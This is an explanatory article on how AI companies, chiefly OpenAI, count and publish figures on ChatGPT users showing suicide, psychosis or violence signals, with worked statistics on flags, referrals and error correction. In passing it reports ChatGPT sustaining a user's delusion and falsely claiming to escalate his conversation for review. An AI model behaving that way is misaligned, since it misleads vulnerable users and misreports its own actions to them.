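# Public reporting by AI companies on users in crisis and on what happens after an alert

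## How a chat message becomes a published figure

Public reporting on users in crisis means the figures AI companies publish about people who show signs of suicide risk, psychosis, mania or intended violence while using a chatbot, and about what the companies did next. The best-known come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and include estimates of how many users show such signs in a given week and a count of cases the company passed to the police. From July 2027, California will also require yearly reports on how often chatbots point users to crisis services.

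Each of these figures reflects decisions that can be wrong in two ways. A company may alert a parent or the police about someone who was writing fiction or venting, or it may do nothing about someone who goes on to die or kill someone else. Whether the totals show how often each error happens depends on what the company counted and at what stage between the message and its consequences.

### Why companies began to publish

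AI companies began publishing figures on users in crisis only recently. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI over his death on August 26, 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that the company's systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* called the suit the first of its kind against OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI described its safeguards in a post but did not report how many users had triggered them.

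OpenAI published estimates two months later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). That October, California also enacted its reporting law for companion chatbots. In February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, led to demands for rules on when an AI company must tell the police about a user.

### One message, step by step

Suppose an adult tells ChatGPT that they have decided to kill themselves. Software scans the message before any person reads it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the tools. A crisis signal is content that such a system treats as a possible sign of danger, and a flag is the mark the system puts on the message, the conversation or the account.

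A classifier usually gives each message a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be to count as a flag, so the number of flags depends on that cutoff. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the Raine complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The same chats could therefore yield 377, 181 or 23 flags, and no cutoff would include messages the classifier failed to recognize.

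Meanwhile, the model replies to the user. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them toward help. A company can sample these replies and publish the share that meets its own standard. That share will mostly reflect ordinary short exchanges, where OpenAI says its safeguards work best. In the same post, OpenAI admits that ChatGPT may correctly name a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its safeguards after many messages.

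A chatbot's statement that it is escalating a conversation is also no evidence that an escalation took place. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) went through the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month in the delusion that he was saving the world. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, which Adler lists among ChatGPT's false promises. Counting escalations by searching transcripts for such statements would therefore include events that never happened.

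The reply to our user should include a crisis referral, a notice pointing to a helpline, text line or similar service. ChatGPT refers users in the United States to 988, the national suicide and crisis line, users in Britain to Samaritans, and users elsewhere to a directory of helplines. OpenAI trained the model itself to make these referrals, so they need not depend on a flag. A chat could in principle contain either one without the other, so the total number of referrals may differ from the total number of flags.

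Referrals appeal to legislators because a company can count them exactly, but the total doesn't show whether the person called or had already seen the same notice dozens of times. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Fortune (2025), summarizing the family's allegations, wrote that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. These accounts can both be accurate, since the complaint describes thousands of chats, and a hundred prompts to seek help would leave many messages without one. Some of those prompts may also not qualify as crisis referrals, because the chatbot could have advised him to talk to somebody without giving a phone number.

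After software flags an exchange, a company can escalate the case, which means taking it beyond the chat to a human reviewer, a parent, a chosen contact, an emergency service or the police. OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior. They can dismiss the case, send it on for deeper investigation, or act against the account. The company could publish figures for each of these decisions. The share of cases dismissed would be especially useful because it would show how often trained people disagreed with the software.

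A count of reviewed cases leaves out cases that no reviewer reached. OpenAI's April 2026 post says human assessment follows a flag but does not mention a backlog. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. If that is accurate, the number of reviews partly reflects how many reviewers the company employs.

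The next step depends on who is in danger. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the remaining route for the suicidal adult in our example, a feature launched in May 2026. The user must already have nominated someone, and that person must have accepted within a week. If the software then detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team reviews the case, with a target of under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and no transcript.

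This design produces two events that can be counted, the warning to the user and the notice to the contact. The difference between the two counts would show how many alarms the reviewers turned down. Neither count would include people who never nominated a contact, and a rise in notices could mean either that more people were in danger or that more people had enrolled. The same limits apply to alerts to parents, which OpenAI sends only when a parent has linked their account to the teenager's. A total of alerts sent also leaves out those that should have been sent but were not. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that found such failures.

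If the message had threatened someone else, the case could have ended in a police referral, in which the company gives information about a user to law enforcement on its own initiative. OpenAI says it refers cases that pose an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time. It made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many users or conversations they came from. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that the announcement also did not give the number of banned accounts, so readers cannot tell how many violent users the company dealt with itself.

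OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, in which a government agency asked the company for data. These requests are easy to confuse with police referrals, but the page gives no count of crisis referrals or of escalations that OpenAI started.

The last stage is finding out what happened to the person, which the company is worst placed to do. OpenAI's descriptions of the process include no step in which a helpline, a parent or a trusted contact reports back. Outcomes become public mostly through courts and newspapers. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. The man was accused of discussing plans to kill his son, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. His arrest does not establish that the danger was real. An alert is even harder to judge when nothing happens afterward.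 If a parent gets an alert and sits up all night with their child, who comes to no harm, the alert may have saved a life or may have been a mistake, and an outsider cannot tell which.

### Messages, conversations and people

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages that show a crisis signal in a stated period. The choice of unit can change the result greatly, so even an accurate count can mislead a reader who mistakes the unit.

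Suppose 100 people use a small service in one week, holding 1,000 conversations that contain 10,000 messages. One person sends 40 messages about suicide across five conversations. Prevalence is then 1% of people, 0.5% of conversations and 0.4% of messages. The next week, with the same traffic, 40 different people each send one such message. A company that published only the share of messages would report no change from 0.4%, although the share of conversations has risen to 4% and the share of people to 40%.

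Counting people instead of messages can hide a user's deterioration. According to the Raine complaint, Adam's flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. A weekly count of users would have counted him as one user in both months, so the increase would show up only in a count of messages.

Some danger is visible in a whole conversation but not in any single message. OpenAI has called recognizing risk that only becomes clear over time a difficult, long-term challenge, with signals that can be subtle and spread out. A system that scores messages one at a time may flag nothing in a conversation that would alarm someone who read all of it.

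A published count of "people" is usually a count of accounts. One person can hold several, and OpenAI says that when it bans a user it may look for and ban that user's other accounts. Someone who shows a signal every week for a year belongs in all 52 weekly figures, so adding those figures together doesn't give a yearly number of people.

OpenAI addresses these problems openly in its reports on other subjects. For July to December 2025, it reported 224 government requests for user data other than the content of chats. It disclosed data in response to 146 of them, covering 307 accounts. A headline writer might give any of these three figures as the number of "requests." In its report on child sexual abuse material for the first half of 2025, OpenAI warned that it may submit several reports about the same user or the same piece of content. A count of crisis referrals needs the same warning,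 because a single user, Adam Raine, might have accounted for a hundred of them.

### Right, wrong and missed

Once the unit is fixed, three standard measures describe how well a detection system works: precision, recall and specificity. Imagine 1,000 chats, in 10 of which the user is in real danger. Prevalence is 1%. The software flags 28 chats, as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
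| Real danger | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No real danger | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 8 of 28, or about 29%. Recall, the share of real cases that the system flags, is 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity, the share of harmless cases that the system does not flag, is 970 of 990, or about 98%. A system can therefore leave about 98% of harmless chats unflagged and still flag more harmless chats than real cases. OpenAI wrote in its October 2025 post that getting useful recall means tolerating some false positives.

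A much worse system might catch only 2 of the 10 real cases and flag 26 harmless chats. Its recall would be 20% and its precision about 7%, but it would also produce 28 flags, so a company that published only the number of flags would publish the same figure for either system.

In the better system, reviewers read the 28 flagged chats and send five on to a parent, a chosen contact or the police. Escalation accuracy covers both how often escalations concern real danger and how often real danger leads to an escalation. The reviewers do well on the first measure, since four of their five escalations involve real danger. But the whole process escalates only four of the ten cases of real danger, because the software misses two and the reviewers dismiss four. The published figure would be five, even if every escalation had been a mistake.

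The example works only because it stipulates which ten people were in danger, which a company doesn't know. A company can estimate precision by checking the cases it flagged, if someone can judge them reliably. Recall takes more work to estimate, because someone has to search the 972 unflagged chats to find the two people the software missed.

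## OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis. The estimates take up three sentences of a post that is mainly about how well ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, responds to people in distress after an October 3 update. OpenAI sorted sensitive conversations into three areas, estimated how common each was, and measured how often ChatGPT's replies fell short of the company's own standard.

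### What OpenAI counted

| Area | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.01% show such signs |
| Suicide | 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% show such attachment |

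A person in psychosis loses touch with reality, for example through delusions, and a person in mania has abnormally high mood and energy. OpenAI started with these two conditions because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out depression, reasoning that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form. A severely depressed user who never mentions suicide may therefore be missing from the table. The table also leaves out users who threaten other people, because the post has no figure for violent intent.

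Emotional reliance means something like an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. Such attachment may be unhealthy, but it is not in itself a sign of crisis.

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The 0.15% of users includes only those who wrote something explicit that points to a plan or an intention. The 0.05% of messages also includes hints and ideation, which means thinking about suicide with or without a plan. A message saying that the user's family would be better off without them might count toward the message figure but not the user figure. The share of users would presumably have been higher than 0.15% under the broader definition, but OpenAI did not publish that number.

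OpenAI seems to use the same definition of possible psychosis or mania for its share of users and its share of messages, so the two can be compared. If 0.07% of users send the 0.01% of messages that show these signs, each of them sends, on average, about a seventh as many such messages as the average user sends messages of any kind. For example, if the average user sends 35 messages a week, people in the 0.07% would send an average of five that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI rounded the 0.01% so heavily that the real number could be anywhere from about two to eight, and the calculation assumes that both shares cover the same week. Still, it suggests that a handful of messages may be enough to include a user in the weekly count, so a small change in how the software classifies messages could move many people in or out of the total.

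OpenAI also notes that one user can show signs of more than one risk, such as self-harm and emotional reliance, and then counts toward each of those figures. The total share of users across the three areas could therefore be anywhere from 0.15%, if the overlap were complete, to 0.37%, the sum of the three shares, if there were no overlap.

### How 0.15% became 1.2 million people

OpenAI gave percentages but no counts of people. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had announced earlier in October that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and journalists multiplied the percentages by that number. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* estimated that 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million had a potentially unhealthy bond to the chatbot, and 1.2 million had conversations that indicated plans to harm themselves. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people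 talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) attributed the self-harm figure to OpenAI itself.

The multiplication is correct. Rounding alone leaves a range of 1.16 to 1.24 million for suicide and 520,000 to 600,000 for psychosis or mania. The possible errors in the percentages are much larger, but a number like 1.2 million is easier to mistake for a head count than "around 0.15%".

Other reports made errors about units and overlaps. DIGIT reported OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages as 0.05% of conversations. If every conversation has 20 messages, 0.05% of messages is one suicidal message per 100 conversations. If each of those messages is in a different conversation, 1% of conversations contain one, 20 times DIGIT's figure. The share would be 0.05% only if every message in the affected conversations were about suicide.

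The 0.05% can't be a share of users. If it were, 400,000 of the 800 million users would show explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. That is fewer than the 1.2 million who show explicit signs of a plan or intent, even though the first group should include the second.

Futurism wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Nothing in OpenAI's post supports that number. Adding the 0.15% for suicide to the 0.15% for emotional reliance gives exactly 2.4 million, which is probably where the number came from. The sum counts anyone in both groups twice and treats people who are only emotionally reliant on the chatbot as suicidal. Platformer's subheading referred to "millions of people" showing either emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. That is possible, but if the overlap were large, the total could be little more than 1.2 million.

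### OpenAI's caveats

OpenAI hedged the estimates more than most of the coverage did. It said they came from an initial analysis and "may change materially" as it refines its definitions and methods and as user behavior changes. It also warned that the conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones.

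The most important caveat is in the footnote on precision and recall, where OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. When a condition is that rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. OpenAI says that one in 10,000 messages shows possible psychosis or mania, so the comparison applies closely to its own data. OpenAI does not say in the footnote whether the published shares come from raw counts of flags or have already been corrected for false positives. Such a correction could change them a great deal.

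Readers would need the error rates of OpenAI's classifiers to make that correction themselves, and the post does not give them. It also omits the number of users or messages analyzed, confidence intervals for the percentages, and the dates of the week or weeks they describe. It does give a sample size for each of its comparisons by clinicians.

OpenAI gave no breakdown by country, language or age. Without ages, readers cannot work out how many of the users with suicidal signs were teenagers, or how many had a parent who could have received an alert.

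OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the same people appear in its figures from week to week. With 1.2 million people showing suicidal signs each week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million if they were always the same people and about 62 million if they were entirely new people every week. Both extremes are unrealistic, but the first would call for sustained help for a fairly stable group and the second for brief help for a very large one.

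Finally, OpenAI does not report how many of the users in the 0.15% saw a helpline number, how many of their conversations reached a human reviewer, or how many of them came to harm. The estimates therefore can't show whether OpenAI was right to escalate a conversation, or whether it missed one that it should have escalated. At most, they could supply the denominator for an error rate, and only if outsiders knew how many of the signals were real.

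### How well ChatGPT replied

The rest of the post's numbers describe ChatGPT's replies, and they come from three different kinds of test.

| Area | Estimated fall in substandard replies in live use | Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians | Automated score on difficult test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | from 27% to 92% |
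| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | from 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | from 50% to 97% |

For live use and the automated tests, OpenAI compared the October model with the August 15 version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. Because the baselines differ, the clinicians' smaller percentages do not contradict the larger ones. But the subtitle's "65-80%" does not reflect the clinicians' finding of a drop of about half or less.

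A 65% fall in the share of substandard replies also means little without the starting rate, which OpenAI does not give. The share might have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. In a million replies to people with suicidal thoughts, the first would leave 70,000 bad replies and the second 7,000. In live use, OpenAI has to recognize a conversation as sensitive before it can count a bad reply, so if its software misses a suicidal user, a bad reply to that user probably goes uncounted.

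The automated scores come from more than 1,000 conversations in each area, which OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled such cases badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical document that accompanied the post, explains that language models do the grading and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that scores 91% on these difficult conversations will probably do better on ordinary ones.

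ABC7 Bay Area reported that OpenAI trains its tools to direct people to crisis helplines "but admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time," which OpenAI did not say. The 9% is the remainder from the 91% score on the difficult suicide test, which measures whether a reply complies with OpenAI's rules as a whole. A reply could include the number for 988 and still fail for something else it contained. Because the test uses difficult cases, the 9% isn't a failure rate in everyday use either. Multiplying it by 1.2 million users to get 108,000 people who received no referral would be wrong for both reasons.

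The 91% is doubtful even as a test score. The addendum splits self-harm into two categories and reports the share of replies in each that were not unsafe. From August to October, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for users who express an intention to harm themselves, and from 0.805 to 0.890 for users who ask for instructions. The post's August figure of 77% is lower than both of those August scores, so it can't be an average of them. OpenAI must have used a different set of conversations or a different standard for the post, and it doesn't explain which.

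Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported new scores for the same two models. The August and October models both scored 0.893 for self-harm intent, so the earlier improvement in that category disappeared. OpenAI may have changed the test conversations or the grader, or used so few conversations that chance affected the scores. The October model still scored higher on requests for instructions (0.943, up from 0.858) and much higher on delusions, psychosis and mania (0.944, up from 0.251). These tests are fairly strong evidence that ChatGPT got better at responding to delusional users, but whether they show improvement with users who say they intend to hurt themselves depends on which version of the test one uses.

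OpenAI also made a set of long conversations, based on real situations and selected because they were likely to go wrong. It estimates that its latest models stayed above 95% reliability in these conversations. This result addresses the weakness in long chats that OpenAI had admitted in August, but it again comes from constructed tests.

### Clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from OpenAI's network of nearly 300 clinicians helped with the October work. Some wrote ideal answers and others rated ChatGPT's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. OpenAI found that its experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which it calls fair.

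Whether 71% agreement is fair depends on what share of replies the clinicians approved, which OpenAI does not report. Two clinicians who each approved half of all replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (64% from shared approvals and 4% from shared rejections). Agreement of 71% would be respectable in the first case but barely better than chance in the second.

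The low agreement matters for every other measure of quality, because a compliance score of 91% or 92% measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's rules, and qualified people often disagree about whether a given reply is good. The clinicians were judging ChatGPT's replies, so their 71–77% agreement can't be used to check the prevalence figures. The 0.15% and 0.07% depend on judging whether a user was suicidal or psychotic, and OpenAI published nothing on how often two clinicians would agree about that.

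### Reception

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, responded in The New York Times the next day. Two weeks earlier, Altman had announced that OpenAI had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler wanted proof of the mitigation. In his essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he called the new statistics a small step but complained that they lacked the historical comparisons needed to show whether things had improved. He asked for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, noting that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other kinds of safety data this way.

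His complaint is right about users. OpenAI gave no earlier figure for the share of users in crisis, so readers could not tell whether 0.15% was a rise or a fall. The complaint is only partly right about replies, because OpenAI did compare the October replies with those of August.

Adler had also warned in an earlier post that AI companies tend to release information that makes them look in control of the problem. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quoted that warning alongside the subtitle of OpenAI's post, which advertised the 65–80% improvement. The worry seems reasonable, because a company that can choose when to publish, what to measure and which baseline to use can usually find a flattering comparison. But a wish to look good doesn't obviously explain why OpenAI published the prevalence estimates, which led to a week of headlines about a million suicidal users.

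On November 3, Georgetown Law (2025) published a more detailed critique by two former technologists from American consumer protection agencies and a former head of the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau. They objected that OpenAI had not explained why it chose its categories and left out others, such as substance abuse. They also objected that it had not described its method in detail or promised to update the figures regularly, and they asked how independent the clinicians were and whether anyone would see their evaluations. In their view, occasional blog posts with one-time figures and metrics chosen by the company are not enough.

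They were a little harsh about the choice of categories, since OpenAI gave a reason for starting with psychosis and mania. Their point about method is harder to answer. Even an outsider with full access to ChatGPT's logs could not reproduce the 0.15% from what OpenAI published, because the post omits the definitions OpenAI's software applied.

Platformer was more favorable, welcoming OpenAI's decision to publish the research. It hoped for updated data in six months or a year, which would show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that the company was exploring easier ways to get help, such as a button in the chat that would reach a helpline or an emergency contact.

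A second estimate of prevalence might not answer Platformer's question, however. The share of users who mention suicide depends mostly on how many suicidal people use ChatGPT and how freely they talk to it, so the figure might rise if a kinder model led more of them to disclose suicidal thoughts. A fall in emotional reliance would be better evidence that the product had improved, because a chatbot's behavior can plausibly make people more or less attached to it.

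The October release gave legislators, clinicians and journalists a rough idea of scale. Perhaps one or two in every thousand weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if the true share were a third of that, it would amount to hundreds of thousands of people a week. OpenAI also promised to include emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies in its standard safety tests for future models.

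### Whether OpenAI updated the figures

OpenAI began to keep that promise within weeks, but it updated only the test scores. The GPT-5.1 addendum of November 12 reports results for mental health and emotional reliance alongside the older categories. It also contains an "early signal on prevalence," which refers to the prevalence of undesired *replies* during trials in which some users received the new model and others the old one. OpenAI gave the directions of change but no percentages, and it warned of wide error bars because bad replies are rare and the trials were small. The October post has no such warning, although the events it counted were also rare.

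These live measurements sometimes disagreed with the test scores. GPT-5.1 Instant, which succeeded the October model, scored 0.883 on the test of difficult mental health conversations, down from 0.944. In live use it appeared to do slightly better than the October model, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI explains that the tests are closer to a worst case, with very long conversations that contain bad replies from earlier models.

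In its December system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI replaced the separate self-harm scores for intent and instructions with a single score, so self-harm intent cannot be tracked separately from August to December. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.938 on self-harm and 0.995 on mental health.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published on February 27, four months after the original estimates, gives no figure for users with signs of suicide risk, psychosis or mania. It puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million and mentions new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It also announces the trusted contact feature and discusses the lawsuits against the company.

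OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes the safety work on GPT-6 Astra, released that September, has none either. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. The figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, cover time spent and breaks taken; for example, fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours straight. The story includes no estimate of how many teenagers showed crisis signals.

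### Why 0.15% of 1.2 billion is a guess

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Taking 0.15% of that gives 1.8 million, but this figure combines a 2025 share with a 2026 user base, and much changed in between.

ChatGPT's user base has also changed. It grew by about 400 million people in a year, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes it as becoming more global and more diverse. This shift was already under way by May 2025, when adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Raicu. Rates of suicidal thinking and people's willingness to write about it differ between countries, and OpenAI's software may not recognize it equally well in every language.

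How often users disclose distress may also depend on what they use ChatGPT for. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice had become the largest category by October 2026, with 28.1% of requests. It is unknown whether people who come for advice disclose more distress than people who want an email drafted.

The product has also changed. In August 2026, OpenAI released a version for teenagers with limits on sensitive topics, and adults can now nominate someone for OpenAI to notify. Some users may write less openly once they know that a message could lead OpenAI to alert someone close to them, such as a parent. OpenAI also said it would revise its definitions and classifiers, and it has had a year to do so.

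New users alone could raise or lower the overall share. Suppose the original 800 million users all stayed and 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million, still showed explicit suicidal signs. If 0.05% of the 400 million new users also showed them, the total would be 1.4 million and the overall share about 0.12%. If 0.30% of the new users did, the total would be 2.4 million and the share 0.20%.

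## Why rare signals are hard to count

The true share of users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent may have differed from 0.15%, even in October 2025. If that figure is the share of users OpenAI's software flagged, it includes people flagged by mistake and leaves out people the software missed. With a signal this rare, tiny error rates can change the total by hundreds of thousands of people.

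### Correcting a count of flags

Let p be the share of users whose messages really contain the signal in a given week, and q the share that the software flags. Among users with the signal, the software flags a fraction equal to its recall. Among everyone else, it flags a fraction equal to 1 − specificity, which is its false-alarm rate. Adding the two groups gives

q = p × recall + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

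A company observes q but wants to know p. Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The top of the fraction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, to remove the flags the software would produce even if nobody showed the signal. The bottom is how often the software flags a real case minus how often it flags a harmless one. Dividing by this difference makes up for the cases the software missed.

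Suppose the software flags 0.15% of 800 million users, or 1.2 million people, and has 80% recall. The table shows what this would imply at three levels of specificity.

| Specificity | Harmless users flagged | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | All real cases | True share (p) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 800,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 million | about 0.06% | 33% |
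| 99.95% | 400,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1.0 million | about 0.125% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 80,000 | 1,120,000 | 280,000 | 1.4 million | about 0.175% | 93% |

These error rates are illustrative, since OpenAI published none and may already have corrected its 0.15%.

A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in specificity nearly triples the estimated number of real cases. Recall matters less. At 99.95% specificity, raising recall from 80% to 95% lowers the estimated share of real cases from 0.125% to 0.105%.

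The two kinds of error can also cancel out. With 80% recall and a specificity of about 99.97%, the true share would be exactly 0.15%, although the software would have wrongly flagged 240,000 users and missed 240,000 real cases. So an accurate total doesn't show how many of the individual flags were right.

If specificity were below 99.85%, false alarms alone would exceed 0.15% of users, and the formula would give a negative number of suicidal people. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the assumed error rates cannot be right. If OpenAI's figure is an uncorrected count, the company's software must therefore have left at least 99.85% of non-suicidal users unflagged in a week. Even at exactly 99.85%, every flag would be a false alarm.

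Covid researchers ran into this problem in 2020, when Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies and found 50 positives. A false-positive rate of 1.5% would have produced all 50. The team estimated the rate at 0.5%, but based that on only two errors in validation samples. A reanalysis, *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), found that zero prevalence was statistically plausible, and that changing recall between 80% and 95% made no difference. It still favored a higher estimate, partly because it was common sense that some people had been infected. Some ChatGPT users are clearly suicidal too, but knowing that isn't enough to determine whether there were half a million or 1.4 million.

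Validation samples need to be large. Edwards and colleagues work through an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had given a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors cuts the estimate to 2.4%. Without that false positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.6%, and with one more it would have fallen below zero. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below 0.01%, a company would have to check about 30,000 harmless users and find no false alarms.

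There is an easier route if clinicians can read a sample of the flagged conversations. Multiplying the flagged share by precision gives the share of users the software flagged correctly, and dividing by recall adds back the ones it missed:

p = q × precision ÷ recall

With precision of 67% and recall of 80%, this again gives 0.125% without requiring a measurement of specificity, though recall is still hard to measure. Gelman and Carpenter's *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (2020) recommends statistical methods that include uncertainty about error rates in the final estimate. A company using them would publish a range instead of a single percentage.

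Error rates also have to use the same unit as the count. Suppose software wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and a single flagged message is enough to flag a user. If errors are random, someone who sends 35 harmless messages a week has a 3.4% chance of being wrongly flagged that week. Among 800 million such users, 27 million would be wrongly flagged. To keep the weekly specificity per *user* at 99.95%, the software could wrongly flag only about one message in 70,000.

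*Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested an AI model that checks the conversations of automated transaction agents, has a similar mismatch. The model's recall of about 20% is for patterns of failure, but its flag rate is for single turns of conversation. The paper therefore treats its corrected figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### From a week to a year

If 0.15% of users showed the signal each week and they were always the same people, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If each week's group were instead an independent random draw from the same user base, a user would have a 99.85% chance of not showing the signal in a given week and a 92.5% chance of going all 52 weeks without showing it. About 7.5% of users, or 60 million people, would then show the signal at least once in the year.

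The share of users affected over a year depends on how many weeks the average affected user spends in the group. A weekly share of 0.15% adds up to 7.8% over 52 weeks, and dividing that by the average number of weeks gives the yearly share. If the average were four weeks, the yearly share would be about 2%, or 16 million people. OpenAI could publish the average without revealing anything about an individual, and this would narrow a fifty-fold range to a single estimate.

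False alarms also build up over a year. At a weekly specificity of 99.95%, the software flags about 400,000 harmless users each week. If these errors fell at random, about 20 million harmless users would get at least one flag in a year. But the errors are probably not random. The software may flag a crime novelist or a student of suicide prevention week after week, in which case the number of harmless users flagged in a year could be much closer to 400,000. The total number of false flags would be the same, but they would make a smaller group look persistently suicidal instead of giving many people one spurious flag each.

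### When the detector changes

Suppose the true share of users who are suicidal stays at 0.125%, and the detection software starts with 80% recall and 99.95% specificity. It flags 0.15% of users. If an update raises specificity to 99.99%, the flagged share falls to 0.11%, which is 320,000 fewer people among 800 million users. If the update instead raises recall to 95%, the flagged share rises to 0.17%. Either update improves the software, but a reader who sees only the flagged share could wrongly conclude that the number of suicidal users has changed.

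A new definition can also change a company's figure when its users haven't changed, as could happen if OpenAI added implicit signs to its user figure. A company can separate the two kinds of change by running the old and new versions of its method on the same week of conversations and publishing both results. OpenAI warns that its figures may not be comparable over time, but the warning doesn't let readers work out how much of a change is real.

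The extreme case is a company that doesn't search for signs of crisis at all. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigations team at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. A count of users in crisis from that search would have been zero, however many there were. In the formula, a detector with no recall and perfect specificity gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

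The AI checker in *Catching One in Five* flagged nothing in the main batch, and the paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true rate. It also argues, incorrectly for signals this rare, that any rate above zero from a detector with low recall must be an undercount. Even with 20% recall, a flagged share of 0.15% would be an overcount if specificity were below about 99.88%.

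How often people use a chatbot can also change the figure. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that people were using ChatGPT more often over time. Someone who sends twice as many messages has roughly twice as many chances to mention suicidal thoughts or to be flagged by mistake. A rising weekly share could therefore reflect heavier use by people who feel no worse than before.

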